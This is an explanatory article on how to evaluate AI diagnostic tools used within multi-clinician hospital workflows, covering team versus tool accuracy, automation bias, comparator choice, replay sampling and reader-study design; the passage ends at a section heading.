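# Evaluating AI Diagnostic Tools Used by Several Clinicians in One Workflow

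## Why the tool's accuracy does not tell you how the team will perform

AI diagnostic tools are programs that take a patient's images, test results or notes and return a finding, such as a suspected clot on a scan, a likely cancer on a mammogram, or a raised risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Developers train these tools on large collections of past cases and usually report how often the tool was right on its own. Hospitals rarely use them on their own, and instead make them part of a workflow, the fixed sequence of steps and people through which a patient's case passes to a decision. Team performance is the accuracy of that final decision, or what happens to the patient because of it. A practitioner is any clinician who makes or contributes to the decision, whether unaided (without the tool's output) or assisted (with it).

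Evidence about tools is much easier to find than evidence about teams. In *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, Hekler and Buettner (2026) cite a count of 521 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised, only 22 of which had been tested in a randomised trial. They argue that researchers should stop comparing AI with physicians and instead test whether physicians perform better with AI than without it.

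### Who sees the output and who decides

In the simplest arrangement, each patient has one clinician, who gets a prompt from the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system who read scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The radiologist sees the tool's output and signs the diagnosis, sometimes after a trainee has made a preliminary reading.

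In British breast screening, two readers (practitioners who interpret images) judge each mammogram. One person or a panel may then arbitrate, reading it again to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements and others arbitrate every recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with an AI tool. The first reader decided without it. Only the arbitrating pair saw the tool's marks, alongside the first reader's opinion, and they made the final decision. The tool's result also counted as the second reading, so if neither it nor the first reader found anything, no second person looked at the mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second readers were human and worked from the first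 reader's annotations, which came from a radiologist in some cases and from the AI in others.

In the third arrangement, an alert passes from one profession to another. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a sepsis tool in two emergency departments in San Diego. The alert went to the nurse, who decided whether to tell the physician, and the physician decided on treatment. The team chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, while a physician with 15 to 20 patients may not have the right chart open when the alert fires. Nurses said they would notify the physician at once for about 55% of alerts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a children's sepsis alert that follows the same route but uses fixed rules instead of machine learning.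 Who receives the alert matters a good deal, but the review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* found that the literature deals with this inconsistently.

### The basic measures, on one set of patients

In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, so its prevalence (the share of patients who have it) is 10%. The tool flags 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80%. It correctly does not flag 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so its specificity is 90%, and the other 90 are false alarms. Of its 170 flags, 80 are right, a little under half. If prevalence were 1%, the same tool would raise about 107 flags per 1,000 patients, and only 8 would be right. Clinicians would have a far worse experience with the tool even though its sensitivity and specificity were the same.

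Most tools produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the tool flags a patient. With a lower threshold, the tool might catch 90 of the 100 sick patients but also raise 180 false alarms among the 900 healthy ones. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. With 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, an AUC of 0.93 means the tool orders 83,700 of them correctly. The AUC does not depend on the chosen threshold or on the clinicians who use the tool.

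A sensitivity figure is close to meaningless without its reference standard, the method used to determine who was really ill. Warren and colleagues counted a woman as positive if pathology confirmed cancer within 39 months of the mammogram, which included cancers that nobody saw at screening. By that standard, the ordinary human workflow had a sensitivity of 48%. For the cancers that screening had originally detected, the figure was 93%.

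A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a result. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the tool's sensitivity, the simplest formula gives 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 72% to 88%.

That formula treats patients as independent, which they often are not. Suppose three clinicians share the 1,000 patients, and clinician A sees 800 of them. If A habitually ignores flags, that habit can affect all 800 outcomes. Patients who share a clinician, team or site tend to have similar outcomes, which is called clustering. Because of it, 1,000 patients provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. Warren and colleagues allowed for clustering by grouping arbitrations made by the same pair of readers.

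### From the tool to the assisted clinician

Suppose the three clinicians, unaided, catch 76 of the 100 sick patients and raise 90 false alarms. The tool, with 80 catches and 90 false alarms, is slightly better than they are. It flags 60 of the 76 they catch and 20 of the 24 they miss. Leaving aside any changes of mind for other reasons, the number they catch with the tool is:

76 + (missed patients whose flag they accept) − (caught patients they let go because no flag appeared)

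The first bracket can range from 0 to 20 and the second from 0 to 16, so the same tool and the same clinicians could end up anywhere between 60 and 96. The tool's accuracy sets those limits, and where the result falls between them depends on the clinicians' behaviour.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used written kidney cases and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the three a physician listed. Physicians scored 37.2% without AI and 57.5% with it, while the model alone (GPT-5) scored 77.1%. In 178 responses the physician's first answer was wrong and the model's suggestion was right, but physicians corrected only 85 of them. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. That is reassuring, but the physicians in the AI group had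 committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which probably helped protect them from being misled, and a radiologist who sees a grey marker before looking closely does not have that protection.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, found the same ordering when they reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and suspected melanomas in six settings drawn from just two studies. In all six, assisted clinicians scored above unaided ones and below the model alone, although in two of them the gain over unaided clinicians was too small to distinguish from chance. *RareLens (2026)*, a study of a rare-disease model, found the same pattern and cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations were on average less accurate than the better partner alone.

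Sometimes there is almost no gap between assisted clinicians and the tool alone. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, reported pooled sensitivity of 83% for unaided readers, 88% for assisted readers and 89% for the tool alone, though the assisted figure came from only three studies, compared with 29 for the tool. One plausible reason the gap differs between tasks is the effort needed to check the tool's output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, whereas checking a fluent diagnostic argument takes about as much thought as making the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion*, a narrative review, offers this as a hypothesis, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

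### From the average clinician to the individual

Patients with the same condition have long received very different care depending on which clinician they see (Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack, 2026). A tool that gives every clinician the same advice may not even out these differences, because clinicians respond to it differently. In the embolism study, some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

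The effect of assistance is assisted performance minus unaided performance, so a positive number is an improvement. The following example shows possible effects for the three clinicians if false alarms stay at 90 throughout.

| Clinician | Patients | With disease | Caught unaided | Caught assisted | Effect of assistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 800 | 80 | 64 (80%) | 56 (70%) | −10 points |
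| B | 100 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) | +20 points |
| C | 100 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) | +20 points |
| All three | 1,000 | 100 | 76 (76%) | 72 (72%) | −4 points |

B and C follow the tool and improve because it is better than they are. A, who is busy, accepts 4 correct flags on patients A would have missed, but also stops looking hard at scans without a flag and so misses 12 patients A would have caught. Those 12 misses are due to automation bias, which means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, in this case the absence of a flag.

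The average effect per clinician is (−10 + 20 + 20) / 3 = +10 points, so a study that gave each clinician equal weight would report a gain. But the clinician who got worse sees 80% of the patients, so the effect on the team is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = −4 points. The hospital now misses 28 sick patients instead of 24, even though the tool on its own was better than the unaided team.

The uneven caseload is realistic. Radiologists in the embolism study ranged from 1 scan a month at the 5th percentile to 30 at the 95th, and readers in the British screening study ranged from 2,300 to 15,000 examinations a year. It is much less certain that busy clinicians gain less from a tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, included an exploratory test of whether the tool's benefit changed with workload. The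 estimate suggested a smaller benefit under heavier load (odds ratio 0.46), but the interval (0.18 to 1.10) included no change. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that high-volume and low-volume radiologists accepted positive flags at about the same rate, but agreement with a tool does not measure accuracy. The table therefore shows a possible effect, and a hospital would have to check whether it occurs.

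### From individuals to the final decision

Team performance is a weighted sum of individual performances when each patient has one clinician, but not when a case passes through several people.

If the tool replaces the second reader, both the first reader and the tool recall 60 of the 100 sick patients, and these patients need no arbitration where agreement is final. Another 36 are recalled by only one of the two. The workflow catches between 60 and 96 patients, depending on how the panel rules on those 36, and neither the first reader's accuracy nor the tool's predicts those rulings. Warren and colleagues counted 93 cancers for which the arbitrating pair overruled the tool's correct recall.

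An alert chain loses patients at each handover. If the tool flags 80 of 100 sick patients, nurses pass on 60 of those, and physicians treat 48 of the 60, then each step succeeds for 75% or 80% of the patients who reach it, but the alert leads to treatment for fewer than half of the sick patients. Physicians will find some of the others without the alert, so the team's sensitivity is higher than 48%, but how much higher depends on which patients the nurses held back. The 55% in San Diego does not show this, because it covers both true alerts and false ones, which nurses are supposed to hold back.

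### Better on average, reliably better, safer

People tend to run these three claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim of "better on average" requires a fair comparison of assisted with unaided work, and it should specify which average is meant. In the table, +10 points and −4 points are both correct averages of the same data. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool should care about the average weighted by patients.

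To count as "reliably better," performance must improve by more than chance would produce, and the gain must also hold across practitioners, including ones the study never tested. Suppose the hospital had got its totals by comparing 1,000 unaided patients one year with 1,000 different assisted patients the next. The 95% interval for the difference of −4 points would be roughly −16 to +8, so the hospital could not tell whether the tool had helped or hurt. Clinician B's 8 catches out of 10 are compatible with a true sensitivity from 49% to 94% (by Wilson's method, which works better with small counts). Clustering adds to the uncertainty, since results from three clinicians are weak evidence about a fourth. More patients would narrow the interval around the average, but a minority of clinicians could still do worse with the tool even if the average gain were positive and precisely measured.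 Finding them requires testing many clinicians, each with enough sick patients.

Higher sensitivity does not establish that a tool makes patients safer, because the extra catches may come too late to matter, or extra false alarms may lead to needless treatment. Establishing safety requires measuring more than one patient outcome. CONCERN, an early-warning system that uses nurses' charting, was tested in a randomised trial of about 60,000 admissions across 74 hospital units. NEJM Journal Watch reported in-hospital mortality of 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others. The project's own page, Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, reports that the risk of death fell by 35.6% while the risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care rose by 24.9%. The system may have saved lives through those extra transfers, or some of them may have been unnecessary,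 but a trial that counted only transfers would have made it look dangerous.

The San Diego sepsis result is encouraging but weaker evidence. After the alert went live, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues' model predicted from earlier trends. They compared two periods without randomising, and they did not follow patients who set off an alert but turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

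## Deciding what the assisted team is compared with

To say that a tool helped, an evaluator has to say what would have happened otherwise, and there is more than one reasonable answer. Strong, Rogers and colleagues also found, after reviewing 140 studies of these tools in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently from one kind of task to another.

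Before anyone collects data, the evaluators write down each step of the workflow, who sees the tool's output and when, who makes the final decision, which outcome they will measure, and the smallest gain that would justify changing the workflow.

### One workflow, written out

EDITH, a randomised trial in British breast screening, is a good model because its designers had to settle most of these points in advance. Its ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes a plan to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres and compare three arrangements.

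| | Present team | Tool as second reader | Tool as triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First step | An expert reads the mammogram | An expert reads the mammogram | The tool scores the mammogram |
| Second step | Another expert reads it | The tool looks for cancers the expert missed | One expert reads it if the score is low, two if it is high |
| Who sees the output | Nobody | Nobody before the first reading | Every expert who reads the mammogram |
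| Arbitration | Standard | Standard | Disagreements, and every very high score |

In all three, the final decision is whether to recall the woman for more tests. The trial has two main outcomes, cancers detected and women recalled, both per 1,000 women screened. The designers set the smallest gain that matters at 1 extra cancer detected per 1,000, a figure they took from an earlier Swedish trial. They will accept at most 2 extra recalls per 1,000 (the non-inferiority margin, meaning the largest increase that would still count as no worse). With 220,000 women in each arm, these limits equal at least 220 more cancers detected and at most 440 more women recalled.

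The tool cannot analyze some mammograms, for instance because of breast implants. Two experts read these mammograms in the usual way, but the women still count in the arm they were assigned to. This is the right choice, because a hospital that adopts the tool will have such patients too.

Even this careful document does not specify whether the arbitrators see the tool's marks when the tool is the second reader, as Warren and colleagues' arbitrators did. The smallest gain is also ambiguous. The registration gives the null hypothesis (the claim the trial tries to reject) as a difference of less than 1 cancer per 1,000. Taken literally, this means the whole confidence interval must lie above 1, so a tool whose true gain was exactly 1 would almost always fail. An ordinary superiority test only requires the interval to lie above zero. Evaluators should state which test they mean.

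### Three possible comparators

The obvious comparator is the present team, and a hospital considering buying a tool nearly always needs this comparison. The comparator has to match how the team actually works. If two experts now read every mammogram, a study of one assisted reader against one unaided reader does not compare the tool with the hospital's current workflow.

The second comparator is the AI alone, with its output taken as the decision. EDITH has no such arm, since at least one expert looks at every image. An AI-only workflow still needs people to take the scan or the history, and a rule for images the tool cannot read. In studies that use written cases, a clinician has already examined the patient and selected the facts, so "AI alone" there includes some unacknowledged human work. Evaluators should describe this workflow as fully as the others.

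The third comparison is with the same team using the tool at a different point in the workflow, which is why EDITH has two assisted arms. A disappointing result may be due to the placement rather than the tool. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two placements on ten datasets of past decisions, four of them medical. In the usual placement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

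In 100 typical cases, the AI contradicted the person's own first judgment about 34 times, and was right in 21 of those cases and wrong in 13. People who received the AI's advice accepted it in only 34% of the 21 cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the 13 where it was wrong, so they decided about 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly. Tie-breakers, who had not seen the advice, sided with the AI in 71% of the 21 cases and against it in 47% of the 13, so they decided about 21 correctly. Tie-breakers caught fewer of the AI's errors, but they did better overall because they agreed with it more often when it was right, and it was right in most of these disagreements.

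Some of this advantage comes from extra labour, since the alternative needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues also calculated the advantage by pairing judgments that people had made separately, so the tie-breakers didn't know there was a disagreement, as a real arbitrator usually would. I would not expect the full 4.45 points on a hospital ward, but the result is a good reason to test more than one placement.

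### The two gains

Khosravi and Huo define two gains, one for each of the first two comparators. Let T be the result of the assisted workflow on a case, scored so that higher is better. Let Y_H be the result if the clinicians had handled the same case unaided, and Y_A the result if the AI had decided alone. Then, averaging over cases:

Gain over the clinicians: Δ_H = average of (T − Y_H)

Gain over the AI: Δ_A = average of (T − Y_A)

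They would keep the combined workflow only if its gains over the clinicians alone and over the tool alone both exceed thresholds set in advance, which may be zero. A hospital can use the clinicians, the tool or both together, and on accuracy grounds it should choose the combination only if it beats the other two options. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, the clinicians caught 76 of 100 sick patients unaided and the tool caught 80, with 90 false alarms each. Suppose the assisted team catches 78, also with 90 false alarms. Its gain is +2 points over the clinicians and −2 points over the tool. A study that compared the team only with the unaided clinicians would report a success, even though the hospital would find two more sick patients by acting on the tool's flags alone. If the tool is weak, a study that compared the team only with the tool could report a success even though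 the team did worse than the clinicians did unaided.

The example is simple because all three options produce the same number of false alarms. When the numbers differ, the evaluators must decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient before they can compare the options on one scale.

The evaluators compute a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for each gain and require both bounds to exceed their thresholds. Because both must pass, the evaluators don't need the stricter standard usually applied to each test when testing two things. If one gain is really absent, a false claim requires its bound to exceed the threshold by chance, which happens at most about 5% of the time.

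Much of the literature measures only the gain over unassisted clinicians. Feuerriegel, in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, lists a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, which found that language models improved physicians' accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29) compared with working without them. That improvement is real but small, and the comparison does not show whether the model alone would have been more accurate.

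When researchers measure both gains, they usually don't find the second. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the meta-analysis that RareLens cites, found that combinations on average beat the human alone but not whichever of the human or AI was better alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reached much the same conclusion from 52 clinical studies. The second gain is possible, though. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of several humans and several AI models gave the most accurate diagnoses in one study, because humans often got the diagnosis right when the models got it wrong, and vice versa.

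### Six clinical settings, and none that beats both

Khosravi and Huo tried the rule on the six chest X-ray and melanoma settings described earlier, where clinicians had judged cases both with and without AI. They scored every clinician judgment and model prediction with a Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient had it and 0 if not. A clinician who gives an ill patient a 70% chance of disease scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and one who gives a healthy patient a 90% chance scores 0.19. Standard errors are in brackets.

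| Setting | Gain over clinicians | Gain over the AI | Readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-rays without patient history, design 2 | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 1,980 |
| X-rays with patient history, design 2 | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 1,977 |
| X-rays without patient history, design 3 | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 875 |
| X-rays with patient history, design 3 | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 875 |
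| Melanoma, plain AI support | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 1,508 |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 1,508 |

None of the six passes the test. Five fall short of the AI by more than two standard errors, and the sixth, melanoma with plain AI support, falls short by 1.9.

Adding the two gains gives the gap between the unaided clinicians and the model. For melanoma with plain support, the gap was 0.0836 + 0.0206 = 0.1042, and assisted clinicians closed 80% of it. In the chest X-ray settings, they closed only 14% to 43%. Both the dermatologists and the radiologists still performed worse with assistance than the model did alone.

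These are reader studies on stored cases, which limits what a hospital can conclude from them. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once and may have remembered it. Clinicians do not normally state probabilities, and the Brier reward penalises a doctor who is right but badly calibrated. Reader studies may also give people little chance to learn when to trust the tool. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that people judge the accuracy of AI input better if they learn the correct answer after each case. A radiologist who works with a tool for a year and learns the patients' outcomes might do better than these readers did, although real hospitals may not provide that feedback often enough.

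### A trial with the tool first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a customised version of the language model GPT-4 at two points in the workflow with 70 American physicians. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders who did not know the source of each answer marked it on a 19-point scale covering the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the next steps. In one group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, and then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers. The model also wrote a synthesis of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

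| Condition | Average score | Difference from conventional resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional resources | 75% | |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | +6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | +9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, close to the median of 89.5%. The assisted team clearly outscored unassisted clinicians in both placements. It scored lower than the AI alone in both, by about 2 and 5 points, but these differences were not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that the team and the AI perform equally well, because the AI's score comes from just 30 sampled responses, five per case.

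Everett and colleagues took the 75% from the second-opinion group's first answers, given before those physicians saw the model's output. There was no separate group without AI. The first-opinion group is therefore still compared with another randomised group, but the second-opinion group is compared with its own earlier answers, so part of the 6.8 points could come from a second look at the case. The physicians also knew that help was coming, which may have made some of them less careful the first time.

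The total score was 3.0 points higher with AI first (−1.7 to 7.6), but this estimate is too uncertain to show which of the two placements was better. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI first was ahead by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). This may be because the model behaved differently in the two placements. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. A second opinion is less useful when it copies the first, and an AI-alone score measured in one placement may not reflect the AI's performance in the other.

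After physicians in the second-opinion group saw the model's output, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

If the AI alone is more accurate, a hospital needs some other reason to keep a clinician in the decision. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 JAMA essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that for many cognitive tasks there may soon be no good reason to do so. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they think doctors will make a superior AI perform worse, because experts tend to override good algorithmic advice and because their own skills fade with disuse. They concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them have a financial stake in AI.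 Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The American Medical Association, which has interests of its own, disagrees. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026) lists the association's reasons as human connection, clinical judgment and responsible stewardship of the technology. The appeal to clinical judgment is partly a claim about accuracy, which the two-gain test can check. The other reasons don't concern accuracy. A patient may want to talk to a person about a frightening result, and someone has to answer for a mistake. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert can be legally and ethically accountable in a way an algorithm cannot, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. Many diagnoses also depend on a physical procedure, such as a colonoscopy, that AI cannot yet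 perform by itself.

A better diagnostic score may also fail to help patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the rate of treatment failure. This result is as much a reason to doubt that the assisted team's gain helps patients as it is to doubt that the AI's does.

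I think these are good reasons to keep clinicians in patient care, but not all of them justify having a clinician review every output. For example, a doctor can explain a result without having checked whether it is right. If a hospital keeps the combined workflow even though it performs worse than the AI alone, it should state its reason and how many missed diagnoses it will accept for that reason, because otherwise it could cite "human oversight" to justify any loss.

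### Recovering the missing comparison after adoption

Once a hospital has adopted the tool, it observes only the assisted result. Khosravi and Huo propose replaying a random sample of cases, with a clinician reading some without the tool and the AI deciding others without the clinician. The AI-only replays often require almost no extra work, because the tool's answers are already on file. The clinician-only replays take a lot of time. In the chest X-ray data, an unaided reading took 176 seconds on average, compared with 117 for an assisted one.

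The evaluators start with a small pilot in which they run all three versions of every case. From it they build a prediction, m, of how the missing version would do on a case with given features. They then give each later case a replay probability, q, and draw at random. The estimated gain for a case is:

T − m − (R / q) × (Y − m)

Here Y is the replayed result, and R is 1 if the evaluators replayed the case and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assisted team got a diagnosis right (T = 1), the pilot predicts that unaided clinicians would be right 80% of the time on such cases (m = 0.8), and the replay probability is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimate is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the evaluators replay the case and the unaided clinician gets it wrong (Y = 0), the correction has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the estimate is 0.2 − 5 × (0 − 0.8) = 4.2.

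The estimate of 4.2 for this case is well above the true gain of 1 because it also has to offset the draws in which the case isn't replayed. Four times out of five, the draw would have left this case out and produced an estimate of 0.2, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 1. Across many cases, the large weight makes up for the similar ones that nobody replayed. The average is correct even if the pilot's predictions are poor, though poor predictions usually make it noisier. A manager picking the interesting cases would ruin the estimate, because then nobody would know the true replay probabilities.

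Under a limited budget, the method replays cases more often where the missing result is hard to predict and where a gain is close to its threshold, and less often where replays cost more. The probability of a replay is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost, so a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely, other things being equal. In simulations where one of the two gains was much harder to establish, this rule confirmed both gains in 77.1% of runs, compared with 65.1% for a standard method that ignores the distance to the threshold. When the two gains were about equally hard to establish, the rule did worse, confirming both in 39.1% of runs compared with 44.4%.

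Small gains are hard to confirm under any rule. In a test built on the chest X-ray data, with about 656 readings and a true gain over the AI of 0.01, replaying every case confirmed both gains only 9% of the time. Human replays can also overstate the tool's benefit, because they measure how well clinicians do without it today. If a year of assistance has weakened their skills, their unaided score will be lower than the old team's.

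### When the decision hides the outcome

Replay works if someone can establish later what was wrong with the patient, but the decision itself often prevents that. If a doctor gives antibiotics to a patient with suspected sepsis and the patient recovers, nobody can tell whether the patient would have recovered without them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out how much an evaluator can still learn. Their example is a Wisconsin court, where a judge who requires cash bail never finds out whether the defendant would have offended if released without it.

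In their design, the AI produces a recommendation for every case, a separate random draw for each case determines whether the human sees it, and the human always decides. The design assumes that every case has some chance of being decided with the advice and some chance of being decided without it, that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision, and that advice on one case doesn't influence decisions on others. The second assumption fails if a doctor tells a patient "the computer flagged you" and the patient behaves differently as a result. The third is hard to meet in medicine, because a doctor may learn from the tool on Monday and apply the lesson unaided on Tuesday.

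Suppose each arm has 1,000 patients. Without the advice, doctors leave 740 untreated, of whom 40 deteriorate and 700 stay well. With it, they leave 750 untreated, of whom 30 deteriorate and 720 stay well. The number of missed patients fell by 10. Nobody can count the patients who received treatment they did not need. But randomisation makes the total number who would stay well untreated about the same in both arms, and 20 more of them avoided treatment in the assisted arm, so needless treatments must have fallen by about 20. The evaluator learns the change in both kinds of error, within the usual margin of chance, without knowing how many needless treatments either arm had.

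Comparing the team with the AI alone is harder, because no patient in the trial was treated on the AI's decision alone. If the AI would have left untreated 50 patients whom the doctors treated, anywhere from 0 to 50 of them might have deteriorated without treatment. The data therefore give only a range for the AI's performance relative to the humans, and the range is narrow only if the AI and the humans mostly agree. An evaluator can compute such a range for any algorithm, including one that was not part of the trial.

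In interim data from 1,891 Wisconsin cases, the risk score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate only a range, but it was enough to conclude that decisions based on the score alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's did. In the clinical reader studies, by contrast, the AI alone performed better, so an evaluator cannot assume which comparator will be harder to beat.

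Even with perfect randomisation, finding out whether treatment would have helped a patient takes stronger assumptions than the framework makes. Under the framework, a treatment is correct if the patient would have deteriorated without it, so treating a patient who would have died either way counts as a success. Diagnostic studies can avoid part of the problem by checking every patient's true condition, whatever the team decided. In breast screening, that means waiting for the missed cancers to appear, as Warren and colleagues did for 39 months.

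## Running a reader study that generalises beyond its readers

In a reader study, or multi-reader multi-case study, several readers judge the same stored cases with and without the tool. If the hospital already knows the outcomes of these cases, it doesn't have to wait years for missed cancers to appear. The study costs much less than a trial and puts no patient at risk, since nobody acts on the readings. Its weakness is that a few readers and a few hundred cases have to represent every clinician who will use the tool and every patient they will see. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical radiology study has 4 to 10 readers, with 25 to 100 cases that have the disease and 25 to 100 that don't.

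The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to run these studies in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of tools that mark suspicious areas on medical images. Most of the advice is just as useful to a hospital running its own study.

### Choosing the readers and the cases

The readers should resemble the clinicians who will use the tool. The FDA warns that a small group of readers with similar training, such as those from a single clinic, may not represent the wider population. A Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), used 17 readers. Nine were residents (doctors still training in radiology), because the study's designers expected residents to differ from one another more than senior staff. Including this many residents helps to measure the variation, but an unweighted average of all 17 readers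 describes a department in which more than half the readers are trainees.

A reader study can make a tool look far better than it is if its readers don't normally do the task. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 Oxford systematic review by Zhao, Packer and colleagues, examined 34 reader studies. In one of them, two general radiologists judged whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye, a task that normally goes to head and neck specialists. Their specificity rose from 48% to 96% with the tool. A hospital whose specialists already do this reading should expect a much smaller gain.

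Ideally the cases would be consecutive patients, or a random sample of them. But if 1 woman in 100 has cancer, a study needs 10,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers, and every reader would have to read all of them twice. Most studies therefore enrich the set by including a much higher share of diseased cases than a clinic would see. The FDA accepts this, and also accepts adding difficult cases if they come from the population the tool is for. It advises against choosing cases by how well the tool did on them.

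Choosing cases because clinicians did badly on them is also risky. Another study in the Zhao and colleagues review used 48 normal scans and 52 oesophageal cancers that every radiologist at the hospital had originally missed. Unaided readers did unusually badly on this set, which left a lot of room for the tool to help.

### Reading every case with and without the tool

One of the two usual designs is the sequential study, in which the reader decides unaided, then immediately sees the tool's output and may revise the decision. This suits a tool intended as a second look, and it compares readers with themselves a few minutes apart. However, extra time and a less careful first answer can both inflate the gain, as in the second-opinion group of Everett and colleagues' trial. To discourage careless first answers, the FDA suggests withholding the tool on a random fraction of cases and not telling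 readers which ones until they have answered unaided.

A crossover study suits a tool whose output is on the screen from the start. The researchers split the cases at random into two groups:

| Cases | Session 1 | Session 2, at least four weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | Unaided | Assisted |
| Group B | Assisted | Unaided |

The washout interval between sessions gives readers time to forget the images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, says longer may be better, and asks for supporting data if a study uses a different interval. It also recommends randomising cases, readers and reading conditions.

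The two groups swap conditions so that any difference between the sessions cancels out. Suppose the tool adds 3 points of accuracy, and readers also do 2 points better in the second session because they have had practice. Group A, which works unaided first, then scores 5 points higher with the tool, while group B, which uses the tool first, scores 1 point higher with it. The average is the correct 3. If every reader had worked unaided first, the measured improvement would have been 5 points.

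For each case, readers usually make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall the patient, and then rate how likely disease is. The ratings are used to calculate an AUC, which the FDA prefers as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity from the yes-or-no decisions as secondary results. The two sets of results can differ. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) reports a modest improvement in AUC with the tool but no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. A hospital should give more weight to the decisions, because ranking cases more accurately by likelihood of disease helps patients only if it changes what clinicians do.

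### Fully crossed and split designs

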